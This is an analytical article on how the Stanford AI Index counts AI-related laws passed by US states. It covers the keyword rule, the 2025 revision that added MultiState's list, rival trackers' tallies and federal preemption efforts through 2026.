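# The AI Index's Annual Count of AI-Related Laws Passed by US States

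## What counts as a state AI law, and the first counts up to 2023

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the AI Index, a yearly report on trends in artificial intelligence. Each edition is named after its publication year and covers the year before. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), the sixth in the series, describes the aim as providing "unbiased, rigorously vetted, broadly sourced data" for policymakers, researchers, executives and journalists, among others.

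Since 2022, the AI Index's policy chapter has included a count of the AI-related laws that US states pass each year. The best-known result is the rise from 49 laws in 2023 to 131 in 2024, published in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). The latest count is 150 for 2025, a record according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

The early editions counted how many new state laws contain a particular phrase, which is a narrower measure than how much the states regulate AI.

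### From bill to law

A state law starts as a bill that one or more legislators introduce in one chamber of the legislature. A committee reviews the bill and may rewrite it before the chamber votes. The other chamber then repeats these steps, and if it changes the text, as it often does, the two must agree on one wording. (Nebraska has only one chamber, so it skips this stage.) Most bills never reach the governor, who signs or vetoes those that do.

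Alabama's Senate Bill 56 of 2022, which limits police use of facial recognition, went through all of these stages. According to the legislation tracker Plural Policy's *SB 56* (2022), the Senate passed the bill on February 1. A House committee drafted a substitute text, the House passed the bill on March 31, the Senate accepted the House's changes on April 5, and the governor signed it the next day. On March 31, the House also replaced its companion bill, HB 197, with SB 56 and postponed HB 197 indefinitely, according to LegiScan's *AL HB197* (2022).

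Two proposals thus produced one law. Companion bills are routine in state legislatures, which is a good reason to count proposed and passed bills separately, as the AI Index does. Another reason is that bills are easy to introduce, so the number of proposals mostly reflects how much attention a subject is getting, while only a law changes what people must do or what a state spends. The AI Index's count of proposals includes all bills, whether they passed, were still pending or had gone inactive.

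### The keyword rule

The appendix to the policy chapter of Stanford HAI's 2023 edition sets out the keyword rule for deciding which laws count. The team searched the full text of bills on the legislative websites of all 50 states for the phrase "artificial intelligence". A bill that became law counts only if the phrase is also in its final version, so a law does not qualify if the phrase was in the bill when introduced but was removed in committee. Each qualifying law adds one to the total, regardless of its length or what it does about AI.

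Counting each law once matters most for omnibus laws, which bundle many separate measures. A footnote in the same chapter warns that this can cause an undercount and gives the federal CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 as an example. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2024* (2025), which republishes the AI Index's national figures, gives the same warning. Its example is the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly US defense bill, which has several AI provisions but counts as one law.

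Some state databases allowed searches only by title, so the team used what the appendix calls "site search functions" for those states. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) describes using Google searches restricted to the official website for a similar problem with the national databases of India and South Africa, and the state searches probably worked the same way. Search engines can miss pages on a legislature's website, so a zero on the AI Index's map is weaker evidence for some states than for others. The appendix does not identify these states, so a reader cannot tell which zeros are less reliable.

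The rule also covers only acts of state legislatures. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, noted in a survey running to August 2022 that Baltimore and New York City had passed limits on the use of AI, and that rulemakings in Colorado and California would affect automated decision-making. The AI Index's state count excludes such city ordinances and agency rules.

### The rule applied to three laws of 2022

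The 2023 edition profiles five state laws from 2022. Vermont's is the clearest case of an AI law, because its title contains the phrase "artificial intelligence" and the whole act is about AI. It creates a Division of Artificial Intelligence within the state's Agency of Digital Services to review the AI that the state government develops, uses or buys. The division must also propose a code of ethics and recommend policies and laws to the legislature.

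California's entry is the Budget Act of 2022, the state's appropriations law for the 2022–23 fiscal year. It qualifies because one provision gives California State University, Sacramento, $1.3 million to improve the campus childcare center, including an "artificial intelligence mixed-reality classroom". The budget adds one law to the total, as does Vermont's act.

Alabama's SB 56 is harder to classify. The AI Index lists it under a title that begins "Artificial Intelligence, Limit the Use of Facial Recognition", the same title that appears in the National Motorists Association's *Alabama Senate Bill 56* (2022). But the legislature changed the text before passing the bill. The Alabama Legislature's *House Judiciary Committee Substitute for SB56* (2022) opens with "Relating to facial recognition technology", and LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2022) lists the enrolled act, the version sent to the governor,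 under a title without the words "artificial intelligence".

The operative section changed too. The companion bill, the Alabama Legislature's *HB197* (2022), originally barred police from relying solely on "artificial intelligence or a facial recognition service" to make an arrest or establish probable cause. The corresponding section of the enrolled act, the Alabama Legislature's *SB56* (2022), refers only to "facial recognition technology match results".

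The rewrite seems to have removed the phrase. If so, the law fails the AI Index's own final-version test, but the team counted it anyway. The 2023 edition's chart shows exactly one Alabama law for 2022, which must be this one. This is only one law in a national total of 21, but it suggests that the team sometimes matched a title or an early draft, although the rule requires the enacted text.

### Two kinds of error

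Even if applied perfectly, the keyword rule would include laws that mention AI only in passing, such as California's budget. Maryland's Conservation Finance Act directs the Department of Natural Resources to study digital tools, including AI, that might help restore the Chesapeake Bay. New Jersey's law on modernizing government websites calls for officials to evaluate each year whether state agencies could feasibly use AI to provide public services. These are three of the five profiled laws, but the AI Index chose the five to illustrate a range, so the proportion may differ among all 21. The 2024 edition of the AI Index introduced grades for how relevant national laws are to AI, but did not extend them to state laws.

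The opposite error is to leave out laws that deal with AI without using the phrase "artificial intelligence". Such a law can regulate algorithms that screen job applicants, or ban deceptive synthetic video of a political candidate. Alabama's enrolled act seems to be such a law, and the Index may have counted it only because of its old title.

Another tally for 2022 gives some idea of how much the definition matters. BSA, a trade group for software companies, tracked bills on AI and on automated decision systems. By August it had found 125 introduced and 6 enacted, while the AI Index counted 60 and 21 for the full year. Timing explains part of the gap in enacted laws, but part must come from differences in what each organization counted as an AI law. The AI Index counted two laws in New Jersey, including the website law, and one in Massachusetts, but BSA reported no enacted AI bill in either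 state.

BSA lists New Hampshire among the states whose new AI laws created commissions or task forces, but the AI Index's map shows no New Hampshire law for 2016 to 2022. Either that law never uses the phrase "artificial intelligence" or the AI Index's search missed it.

A tracker at American University counted 27 AI laws in 14 states from 2019 to 2022, 16 of which concerned task forces. The AI Index counted 21 in 2022 alone. Their counts of proposed laws for 2022 were close, at 58 and 60, but may not cover the same bills.

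### The figures for 2021, 2022 and 2023

The first state figures, in the 2022 edition, came from Bloomberg Government, a subscription service for people who work with government, rather than from the keyword rule. The service classed a bill as AI-related if it contained any of several keywords, such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or "algorithmic bias". Its series began in 2012 with two New Jersey bills on driver's license endorsements for autonomous vehicles. For 2021 it counted 131 proposed bills, of which 26 became law.

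That is a pass rate of 20%, or one in five. The chapter's highlights page wrongly gives the states' rate as one in 50. That is the rate the chapter reports for Congress, and it seems to be in the wrong bullet point.

The 2023 edition replaced Bloomberg's data with the AI Index's own search. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) repeated the rule almost word for word, including an outdated line limiting it to laws passed through 2022.

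| Edition | Year covered | Proposed | Passed | Share passed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2021 | 131 | 26 | 20% | Bloomberg Government; several keywords; 50 states and Washington, DC |
| 2023 | 2022 | 60 | 21 | 35% | AI Index; "artificial intelligence" in the final text; 50 states |
| 2024 | 2023 | 150 | 38 | 25% | Same rule as the 2023 edition |

Read straight down, the table shows state activity collapsing in 2022 and recovering in 2023. Nothing of the kind need have happened. Between the first row and the second, the source changed, the list of search terms shrank to one phrase, and Washington, DC, dropped out. (The 2022 edition's map attributes six of the 131 proposals to the capital.)

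The 2023 edition also charts earlier years under the new rule, and that chart shows the break. Its vertical scale stops at 60, too low for the 131 proposals reported for 2021. Searching for one phrase gives a much smaller count for the same year. The 2021 figures therefore belong with Bloomberg's series and cannot be used as a starting point for the later ones.

Counts of bills proposed and laws passed are also easy to confuse because two pairs of them happen to match. Bloomberg counted 131 bills proposed in 2021, and the AI Index counted 131 laws passed in 2024. The number of bills proposed in 2023 and the number of laws passed in 2025 are both 150.

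The rows for 2022 and 2023 use the same rule, so they can be compared. Proposals grew two and a half times and laws by about 80%, so a smaller share of proposals passed. That share is only a rough guide, since many legislatures carry bills over from the first year of a session to the second. In 2022 twelve states passed at least one AI-related law, led by California with five and Maryland with three. In 2023 California led again with seven, followed by Virginia with five and Maryland with three.

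Few exact counts are available for the years before 2022 because the charts print a number only on the last bar. The text of the 2023 edition reports that states passed one such law in 2015, out of five proposed. The text gives this share as 16%, although one in five is 20%. The 2025 edition reports one law for 2016.

The rest has to come from the maps, which show each state's total over several years. The state totals in the 2023 edition add up to 57 laws for 2016 to 2022. Subtracting the 21 passed in 2022 leaves 36 for 2016 to 2021, which neither the 2023 nor the 2024 edition breaks down by year. Bloomberg's count of 26 laws for 2021 would account for most of those 36.

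The 2024 edition also slightly revised the counts for earlier years. The state totals on its map add up to 96 laws for 2016 to 2023, one more than the 57 previously counted through 2022 plus the 38 counted for 2023. The extra law is from Florida, which had none through 2022 on the older map but two through 2023 on the newer one, only one of which dates from 2023. The number of bills proposed in 2022 also rose, from 60 to 61. The 2025 edition made a much larger revision, raising the 2023 count from 38 laws to 49 after supplementing the keyword search with a list from the tracking firm MultiState.

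## The jump from 49 laws in 2023 to 131 in 2024

US states passed 131 AI-related laws in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index, up from 49 in 2023 and one in 2016. The one-year rise is 167%. The state totals on the report's map add up to 265 laws for 2016 to 2024, so almost half date from 2024.

California passed the most AI-related laws in 2024, with 22, followed by Utah with 12 and Maryland with eight. Virginia passed six, and Illinois, New Hampshire and New York passed five each. The top three states account for about a third of the total, so the rise was not limited to California. The number of states with no AI-related law fell from 19 on the 2024 edition's map to seven on the newer one: Alaska, Arkansas, Kansas, Missouri, Montana, Oklahoma and Rhode Island. The total rose even though Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota, whose legislatures normally meet only in odd-numbered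 years, had no regular session.

Unlike the previous two editions, the 2025 edition does not report how many AI-related bills state legislators proposed, although its appendix still explains how to count them. Readers therefore cannot calculate what share of the 2024 proposals passed.

### Why the 2023 figure changed from 38 to 49

The AI Index first reported 38 laws for 2023, and its next edition reported 131 for 2024. The counting method changed between the two editions. According to the 2025 appendix, the team began to include laws that never use the phrase "artificial intelligence" but were on a list from MultiState, a government affairs firm that tracks state bills for its clients.

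MultiState defines AI laws broadly. Its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) says the tracker covers generative AI, study task forces and budget items that encourage investment in AI, as well as autonomous vehicles and facial recognition. A law on self-driving cars may not contain the words "artificial intelligence". Alabama's 2022 facial recognition law would fit MultiState's definition.

The state maps show how far back the revision went. Subtracting the 131 laws of 2024 from the newer map's 265 leaves 134 for 2016 to 2023, against 96 on the 2024 edition's map. The count of older laws thus grew by 38, of which 11 are from 2023 and 27 from 2016 to 2022. (It is a coincidence that the 2023 count was also 38 before the revision.)

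| State | 2016–23, 2024 edition | 2016–24, 2025 edition | Passed in 2024 | 2016–23, implied by 2025 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 13 | 42 | 22 | 20 | +7 |
| Virginia | 6 | 17 | 6 | 11 | +5 |
| Florida | 2 | 9 | 4 | 5 | +3 |
| Illinois | 4 | 11 | 5 | 6 | +2 |
| New Hampshire | 0 | 6 | 5 | 1 | +1 |
| Maryland | 10 | 17 | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| All 50 states | 96 | 265 | 131 | 134 | +38 |

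The 2025 edition gives separate 2024 figures for only 15 states, so this subtraction does not work for every state. It still works for Texas because the legislature did not meet that year. The three laws Texas gained between the two maps must therefore all predate 2024. New Hampshire's extra law may be the one that the trade group BSA reported in 2022 and the AI Index had left out.

Maryland's count of older laws fell from ten to nine. Adding laws from a list cannot lower a state's total, so the team must also have dropped a Maryland law or moved it to 2024. The 38 is therefore the net of at least 39 additions and at least one subtraction.

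Most of the added laws probably came from the MultiState list, the only new source that the appendix describes. But Stanford HAI does not explain the revision, and the chapter gives the figure of 49 without mentioning the earlier 38. A footnote does explain why the totals for other countries changed. Better searching may also have added some laws, since the 2025 edition dropped the earlier warning about state databases that allow searches only by title.

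As far as the appendix shows, the team applied the broader rule to every year in the series, so the counts of 49 and 131 are comparable. Starting from 38 instead would make the rise 245%, but some of that would come from the change of rule.

Even the like-for-like comparison would exaggerate the rise if MultiState's list covered 2024 more thoroughly than earlier years. This is hard to rule out because Stanford HAI does not report how many of the 131 laws came from the list. But the revision raised the count for 2016 to 2022 by 47%, from 58 to 85, and the count for 2023 by only 29%. If the list had covered older years thinly, it would probably have raised the 2016 to 2022 count by a smaller percentage than it raised the 2023 count. The rise is also too large to be mainly an effect of the list. Even if 55 of the 131 laws had come from it, the number found by keyword would still have doubled,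 from 38 to 76.

State legislators introduced far more AI bills in 2024 than in 2023. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* reports 635, up from fewer than 200.

### What the 2024 laws do

The 2025 edition profiles five of the 131 laws, some from states with many AI companies and some from states with few.

The most ambitious 2024 law was Colorado's SB 205, known as the Colorado AI Act. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, which help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Companies that develop or use such systems would have had to guard against discrimination, assess the systems' impact regularly, and let consumers correct or appeal decisions. Of the 20 bills on automated decision-making in Consumer Reports' *State AI Legislation Tracker* (2024), only Colorado's and an Illinois bill against algorithmic discrimination in employment had become law.

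Colorado's act never took effect. The legislature first postponed it from February to June 2026. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that starts in January 2027, which the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) calls a "lighter-touch" regime. The new law still requires notice to people when AI plays a part in decisions about jobs, healthcare or housing, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The original remains one of the 131 because the AI Index counts the laws that states pass, whether or not they take effect.

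California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to offer a free tool for detecting AI-generated content and to make sure that such content carries clear, permanent disclosures. The penalty is $5,000 per violation.

Alabama's law makes it a crime to distribute deceptive AI-generated media within 90 days of an election in order to mislead voters or harm a candidate. Repeat offenses can be felonies. The law exempts satire, news reporting and media with a clear disclaimer. According to the law firm BCLP, media is deceptive if it shows a person saying or doing something they did not, a reasonable viewer or listener is likely to believe it, and AI created it. An equally misleading video edited by hand would seem to fall outside the law.

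The other two examples have little to do with AI. Massachusetts authorized $1.26 billion for information technology, cybersecurity and broadband, of which $25 million, or 2%, is for bringing AI and machine learning into state government. New York's law requires social media companies to publish their terms of service and file reports on them with the attorney general. Stanford HAI's description of that law does not mention AI. The law was presumably counted because its text mentions AI in passing or because it was on the MultiState list.

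The 2024 count excludes some of that year's most prominent AI bills because governors vetoed them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required safety testing of the most advanced AI models before release. Louisiana's governor vetoed two bills on deceptive AI content in elections.

### Deepfakes

Much of the 2024 legislation was about deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated images, audio or video of people saying or doing things they never did. State laws mostly target deepfakes that are meant to influence elections or that depict people in sexual situations without their consent.

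The 2025 edition uses deepfake data from the advocacy group Public Citizen, and some of its figures conflict. Five states had laws on election deepfakes before 2024: California, Michigan, Minnesota, Texas and Washington. The chapter's highlights page lists 15 more states as having "introduced similar measures" in 2024, but the main text gives 12.

The higher figure is correct. Public Citizen's October 2024 press release, *Twenty States Enact Laws to Regulate Political Deepfakes*, also counts 15 new states, with Delaware the latest. By October 15, the bill-by-bill table in Public Citizen's *Tracker* listed 21 election deepfake laws enacted in 2024, in 17 states. Two of those states, California and Minnesota, already had such laws, which leaves 15 new ones. "Introduced" is also too weak, since all 15 had enacted laws.

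The AI Index's figures for sexual deepfakes are also hard to reconcile. According to the main text, 25 states had laws protecting everyone and another five had laws protecting only minors. That total of 30 is close to the 32 states that Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) counts as having such laws in January 2025. Yet the AI Index also calls Wyoming and Ohio the only states without "any form" of regulation on the subject, which makes sense only if it counts bills still pending in the other 18 states. The highlights page adds that 24 states had passed deepfake regulations by 2024, which matches neither the election total nor the total for sexual deepfakes.

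A chart in the same chapter shows 20 election laws and 36 laws on intimate imagery. These seem to be figures for 2024 alone, because the chapter usually labels running totals as sums. Other trackers have similar figures. MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026) counts 29 laws on explicit deepfakes in 2024, passed by 22 states, and Ballotpedia had already counted 52 deepfake laws of all kinds by July 10. If the AI Index included nearly all of these laws, deepfake laws make up roughly 40% of its 131. It has not published a breakdown by subject that would show the actual share.

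Passing a law did not guarantee its enforcement here either. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present* (2026) records that a federal judge blocked California's AB 2839, on deceptive election content, on October 2, 2024. Governor Newsom had signed it about two weeks earlier.

### Why the number rose

Stanford HAI does not explain the rise in state laws. It does suggest that the number of AI bills in Congress grew because policymakers were responding to greater public awareness of AI and to its new capabilities, especially those of generative AI.

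The same explanation fits the states well, though the evidence for it is the close timing of events. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, only weeks before most legislatures began their 2023 sessions. By 2024, legislators had had a full year to draft bills. States had been passing deepfake laws since 2019, but Pluribus News, which covers state policy, reports that momentum grew after ChatGPT's debut, as new tools made fake images, video and audio easy to produce. In January 2024, as many legislatures were starting work, fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online and drew attention to sexual deepfakes. *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025), a study of 319 state deepfake bills from 2019 to 2024, also found a surge in 2024.

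The 2024 elections explain a smaller part of the rise. In Public Citizen's table, election deepfake laws went from three in 2023 to 21 in 2024. If the AI Index counted all of them, those 18 extra laws make up about a fifth of its increase of 82. The approaching vote probably affected the timing of these laws more than anything else did. Wisconsin, for example, passed a law on AI in campaigns in March 2024 even though, according to a memo from the Montana Legislature (2024), it already had a 1973 law against false representations of candidates that might apply to deepfakes. But elections cannot explain the laws on sexual deepfakes, hiring or government technology, and the AI Index's total rose again in 2025, when there was no national election.

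Another common explanation is that states acted because Congress did not. The Montana memo makes this argument about AI in elections, and Pluribus News' *6 major AI bills passed in ‘24* (2024) contrasts Congress, which was considering AI bills, with the states, which were passing them. Federal agencies also did little before the November election. According to Public Citizen, the Federal Election Commission decided against making rules on campaign deepfakes, and the Federal Communications Commission could not finish its rules for broadcasters in time. Federal inaction helps explain why the laws came from the states, but it doesn't explain the jump from 2023 to 2024 well, because Congress had passed hardly any AI laws in 2023 either.

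As AI spreads, more budgets, procurement rules and laws on other subjects mention it, which may explain part of the rise. The laws from Massachusetts and New York are examples, but they don't show how common this is. An overview of state AI bills from 2019 to 2024 by VCU, a public university in Virginia, found that most of those that passed regulated the use of AI, set up commissions or study groups, or updated education and workforce programs. That suggests that laws that mention AI only in passing are a minority, although VCU may have chosen its bills differently from the AI Index. The AI Index could have measured this directly by extending its relevance grades to state laws, but the 2025 edition dropped the grades.

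## 150 laws in 2025, rival tallies, and the count so far in 2026

US states passed 150 AI-related laws in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index. The total was up 15% from 131 in 2024, when it had more than doubled. California passed 20, Texas 12 and New York 10. Maryland may have passed 11, since its running total on the Index's map rose by that many from the previous edition. California has passed 62 since 2016, more than twice as many as Maryland, which is next with 28.

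The new laws vary in how much they regulate AI. California's SB 53 makes developers of the largest AI models publish their safety protocols and report incidents. Utah's HB 452 requires companies that offer mental health chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act began as a broad regulatory bill, but legislators removed most of the duties for private companies before passing it. Montana's SB 212 instead protects a "right to compute" and allows only narrow government restrictions on the lawful use of computing tools, including AI.

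Five states left the list of those with no AI-related law: Alaska, Arkansas, Kansas, Montana and Oklahoma. Only Missouri and Rhode Island remain.

### Are the two zeros right?

Rhode Island's count of zero is misleading because, according to MultiState's *Rhode Island*, the state enacted two deepfake laws in 2025. One extends a 2018 law against sharing sexual images without consent. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Knight bill prohibiting deepfake sexual exploitation enacted* (2025) presents it as a law about AI-generated content, but describes the images it covers as created by a digital device or altered by digitization. If the law itself uses only those terms, it does not meet the keyword rule.

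The other law regulates deceptive synthetic media in election campaigns. The ACLU of Rhode Island's *Synthetic Media in Elections* (2025) reports that the group asked the governor to veto the bill, but it became law on July 2. The law's title refers to "synthetic media" rather than AI. Either the final text never uses the phrase "artificial intelligence" or the AI Index's search missed the law.

Missouri's count of zero looks more accurate, at least for deepfakes. In mid-2025 it was one of three states without a deepfake law, along with Alaska and Ohio, according to Recording Law's *Missouri AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026). Its senators were still debating disclaimers for AI-made political ads and a ban on sexual deepfakes of minors in early 2026, as Government Technology's *Missouri Lawmakers Consider Limits to AI Identity, Deepfakes* reports. The count may not stay at zero, because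 in May 2026 the legislature passed an omnibus health bill that bans advertising AI as able to provide therapy, and by mid-2026 the bill was awaiting the governor's signature, according to the legal reference site ungovr's *Missouri* (2026).

### Did the counting rule change again?

The Rhode Island case may also indicate how the AI Index counted laws in other states. MultiState lists both of Rhode Island's deepfake laws, so both should have counted under the method of the 2025 edition, which supplemented its keyword search with MultiState's list. A footnote in the 2026 edition gives only the keyword rule, and Stanford HAI acknowledges there that the rule probably captures only part of what states are doing about AI.

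Yet the laws previously added from MultiState's list seem to have stayed in the count. The state totals on the 2026 edition's map add up to 416 for 2016 to 2025. Subtracting the 150 laws of 2025 leaves 266 for 2016 to 2024, almost the same as the 265 on the map in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025). If the team had gone back to the keyword rule for every year, the 2016 to 2024 total would probably have fallen by dozens.

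The series therefore seems to use keyword search plus MultiState's list through 2024, but keyword search alone for 2025. If so, the 2025 figure is too low to compare directly with the 2024 one. The size of the mismatch is uncertain, but the 2023 count, which rose from 38 to 49 in the revision that added the list, gives a rough idea. If the same proportion applied to 2024, the keyword search alone would have found about 102 laws that year rather than 131.

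### Legislatures that meet every second year

The legislative calendar, by contrast, makes 2025 look busier. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, according to MultiState and *State Technology Policy Report 2025* by Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) at New York University (NYU). Nearly all the AI-related laws these four states passed in 2025 therefore add to the increase.

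Between the two editions' maps, Texas gained 12 laws, North Dakota nine, Montana eight and Nevada two. Without those 31 laws, the national total would have fallen 9%, from 131 to 119.

This subtraction assumes that the AI Index did not revise the four states' older totals. The assumption holds for Texas, because the 2026 edition separately reports 12 laws there for 2025. The older total for all 50 states grew by only one law, so the true figure is probably close to 120 unless larger additions and removals canceled out.

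The apparent change of counting rule is a bigger problem. Compared with the rough estimate of 102 laws for 2024, 119 would be a 17% rise rather than a fall. So the 46 states that meet every year passed somewhat fewer or somewhat more laws than in 2024, depending on how much of the 2024 count came from MultiState's list, but in either case the number did not surge as it had the year before.

Individual states' counts changed much more than the total. New York passed ten laws in 2025, up from five in 2024, while Utah passed about seven, down from 12. Massachusetts passed four laws in 2024 and Idaho passed three, but their running totals did not change in 2025.

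Comparing two odd-numbered years avoids the calendar problem. The AI Index counted 49 laws in 2023 and 150 in 2025, so the annual number tripled in two years.

### Rival tallies

Several other organizations count state AI laws, and their totals for the same year can differ severalfold.

For 2023, BSA's *State AI Legislation Surges by 440% in 2023* (2023) counts 14 laws by late September. The software trade group included bills on specific uses of AI, governance, task forces and the government's own use of AI. The 440% increase in the title, to 190 bills, implies about 35 bills in 2022, but BSA had reported 125 for the first eight months of that year. It seems to have narrowed its definition between the two counts.

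*What You Need to Know About State AI Regulations*, a Politico briefing (Culhane and Izaguirre, 2024), counts 20 laws in 15 states for all of 2023. Eight regulate government use of AI, and three limit AI in campaign communications. The count also includes privacy laws from six states that restrict the use of AI in profiling (automated predictions about a person). Such laws need not contain the phrase "artificial intelligence", so the AI Index's 49 may not include all of Politico's 20.

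Five more tallies for 2025 range from 20 to 159 laws. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* reports 144, up from 99 in 2024. Brennen and colleagues report 159. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) gives roughly 100 laws in 38 states. A press release from the Transparency Coalition (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for protections against AI harms, gives 73 laws in 27 states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counts 20.

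| Year | Source | Laws | Counted through | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI Index | 49 (first reported as 38) | Full year | "Artificial intelligence" in the final text, plus MultiState's list |
| 2023 | Culhane and Izaguirre | 20 | Full year | AI laws, including privacy laws that restrict profiling |
| 2023 | BSA | 14 | Late September | AI uses, governance, task forces and government use |
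| 2024 | AI Index | 131 | Full year | Same as for 2023 |
| 2024 | MultiState | 99 | Full year | Broad, including task forces, budget items and self-driving cars |
| 2025 | Brennen and colleagues | 159 | Full year | AI laws, with data center laws counted separately |
| 2025 | AI Index | 150 | Full year | "Artificial intelligence" in the final text |
| 2025 | MultiState | 144 | Full year | Same as for 2024 |
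| 2025 | Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | About 100 | Not stated | Not stated |
| 2025 | Transparency Coalition | 73 | Late October | Not stated |
| 2025 | Future of Privacy Forum | 20 | Fall | Laws with direct implications for private companies |

The tallies differ mostly because organizations define an AI law differently. MultiState's 144 laws, for example, include 67 that restrict deepfakes, 27 that impose no requirements (such as laws that create a study group), and 22 that apply only to the public sector. The other 28 impose requirements on private companies that develop or use AI.

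The Future of Privacy Forum counts roughly that last group. It leaves out changes to criminal law, which removes many deepfake laws, as well as laws that cover only government use or mention AI in passing. It also excludes entire subjects, including elections, housing and public education. New York's law against rent-setting software that helps landlords avoid competing is one of MultiState's 28, but probably falls under the Forum's housing exclusion. MultiState and the Forum get 28 and 20 when they use similar definitions, so the gap between 144 and 20 is mostly due to counting for different purposes.

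Cutoff dates matter less, because the Transparency Coalition counted until late October and NYU had already found 121 laws by July 1. The figure of roughly 100 laws in 38 states may be older, since it is closer to NYU's midyear count of 121 in 39 states than to its year-end count of 159 in 46.

The three broadest tallies for 2025 are 144, 150 and 159, but totals this close can still include different laws. MultiState counts two laws from Rhode Island, while the AI Index counts none. A budget that mentions an AI project might count only in the AI Index's tally.

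### Growth of 15% or 45%

MultiState's count rose 45% between 2024 and 2025, three times as fast as the AI Index's. Most of the difference between the two is in the 2024 counts, where the AI Index has 32 more laws than MultiState. For 2025, it has only six more.

The apparent change of rule would explain this well. If the AI Index added MultiState's laws to its own in 2024 but not in 2025, its total was bound to move closer to MultiState's. Measured from the estimated 102 laws for 2024, the AI Index's total would have grown by 47%, close to MultiState's figure. The match may be partly luck, because the estimate assumes that MultiState's list contributed as much to the count in 2024 as in 2023.

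MultiState's growth rate also needs adjusting. MultiState explains that it counts by legislative session, so its 2025 list includes two Virginia bills that became law in 2024. Counting them in 2024 would lower the increase to 41%. The four states with biennial legislatures affect the rate far more. If MultiState's list has about as many laws from those states as the AI Index's 31, its total for the other 46 states rose only from 99 to about 113, or 14%.

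MultiState counted 1,208 AI bills in 2025, up from 634 in 2024, while the share that became law fell from 16% to 12%. Some of those bills are duplicates, because MultiState counts New York's companion bills separately when legislators introduce them but as one when they pass.

### The count so far in 2026

Twenty-nine states had enacted a total of 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026), which updates the NYU count. NYU also found 28 laws on data centers, which it counts separately.

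| | By July 1, 2025 | All of 2025 | By July 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laws | 121 | 159 | 109 |
| States with an AI law | 39 | 46 | 29 |
| Data center laws | 27 | 37 | 28 |

If states pass as many AI laws in the second half of 2026 as they did in the second half of 2025, the 2026 total will be about 147. Data center laws show why the categories matter. Oklahoma's new law makes electric companies set rates that cover the cost of serving data centers. A law like this doesn't have to mention AI, and the AI Index would count it only if it did.

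Chatbots were the most active subject. Brennen counted more than 100 bills and 14 laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports close to 100 chatbot bills and at least a dozen laws. Trackers' counts are much closer on a narrow subject like this than on AI as a whole.

*CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) summarizes the newest annual review, a survey that the tech trade group CCIA released on December 1. The review does not give a total for enacted laws. Nearly every state with a 2026 session introduced AI legislation. California had not enacted an AI law by July 1 but has since enacted several on chatbots and digital replicas. NYU publishes its full-year count each December, and the AI Index will cover 2026 in its 2027 edition. The four biennial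 legislatures are out of session again, so a total near 150 would mean that the other states had passed more laws than in 2025.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and directed the Commerce Department to identify them. It also threatened to withhold some federal money from states, including broadband grants from the BEAD program. The order exempted child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own purchases of AI, among other subjects.

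An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The surest route to preemption is an act of Congress, and Congress has not passed one. In July 2025 the Senate removed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a spending bill. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that the White House published a framework for a federal standard in March 2026, after two attempts at preemption had failed in Congress. *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2026), from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, notes that there was still no comprehensive federal AI statute as the states' 2026 sessions were closing.

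Brennen suggests that the federal pressure may nonetheless have reduced the number of states passing AI laws, which fell from 39 by July 1, 2025, to 29 a year later. Much of that drop occurred because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota had no regular session in 2026. All four passed AI laws in 2025, and their sessions end by early June, so they were almost certainly among the 39. Among the other 46 states, the number fell from 35 to 29.

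Even that comparison may exaggerate the decline. Of the 21 states without a new AI law by July 1, 2026, ten were still in session, four have biennial legislatures that did not meet this year, and seven had met and adjourned without enacting one. Missouri was probably among the seven, and its governor had yet to act on the health bill. If all ten remaining legislatures pass an AI law, at least 39 of the 46 states with sessions in 2026 will have enacted one, compared with 42 states in 2025.

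The number of laws suggests the opposite. If NYU's count for the first half of 2025 included about 31 laws from the biennial legislatures, as the AI Index's does for the year, the other states had passed about 90 by July 1, 2025. They had passed 109 by the same date in 2026, about a fifth more, even though some of them, such as Oregon and North Carolina, hold shorter sessions in even-numbered years and many legislators are campaigning. Before the order, Brennen and colleagues had predicted that these factors might slow legislation in 2026.

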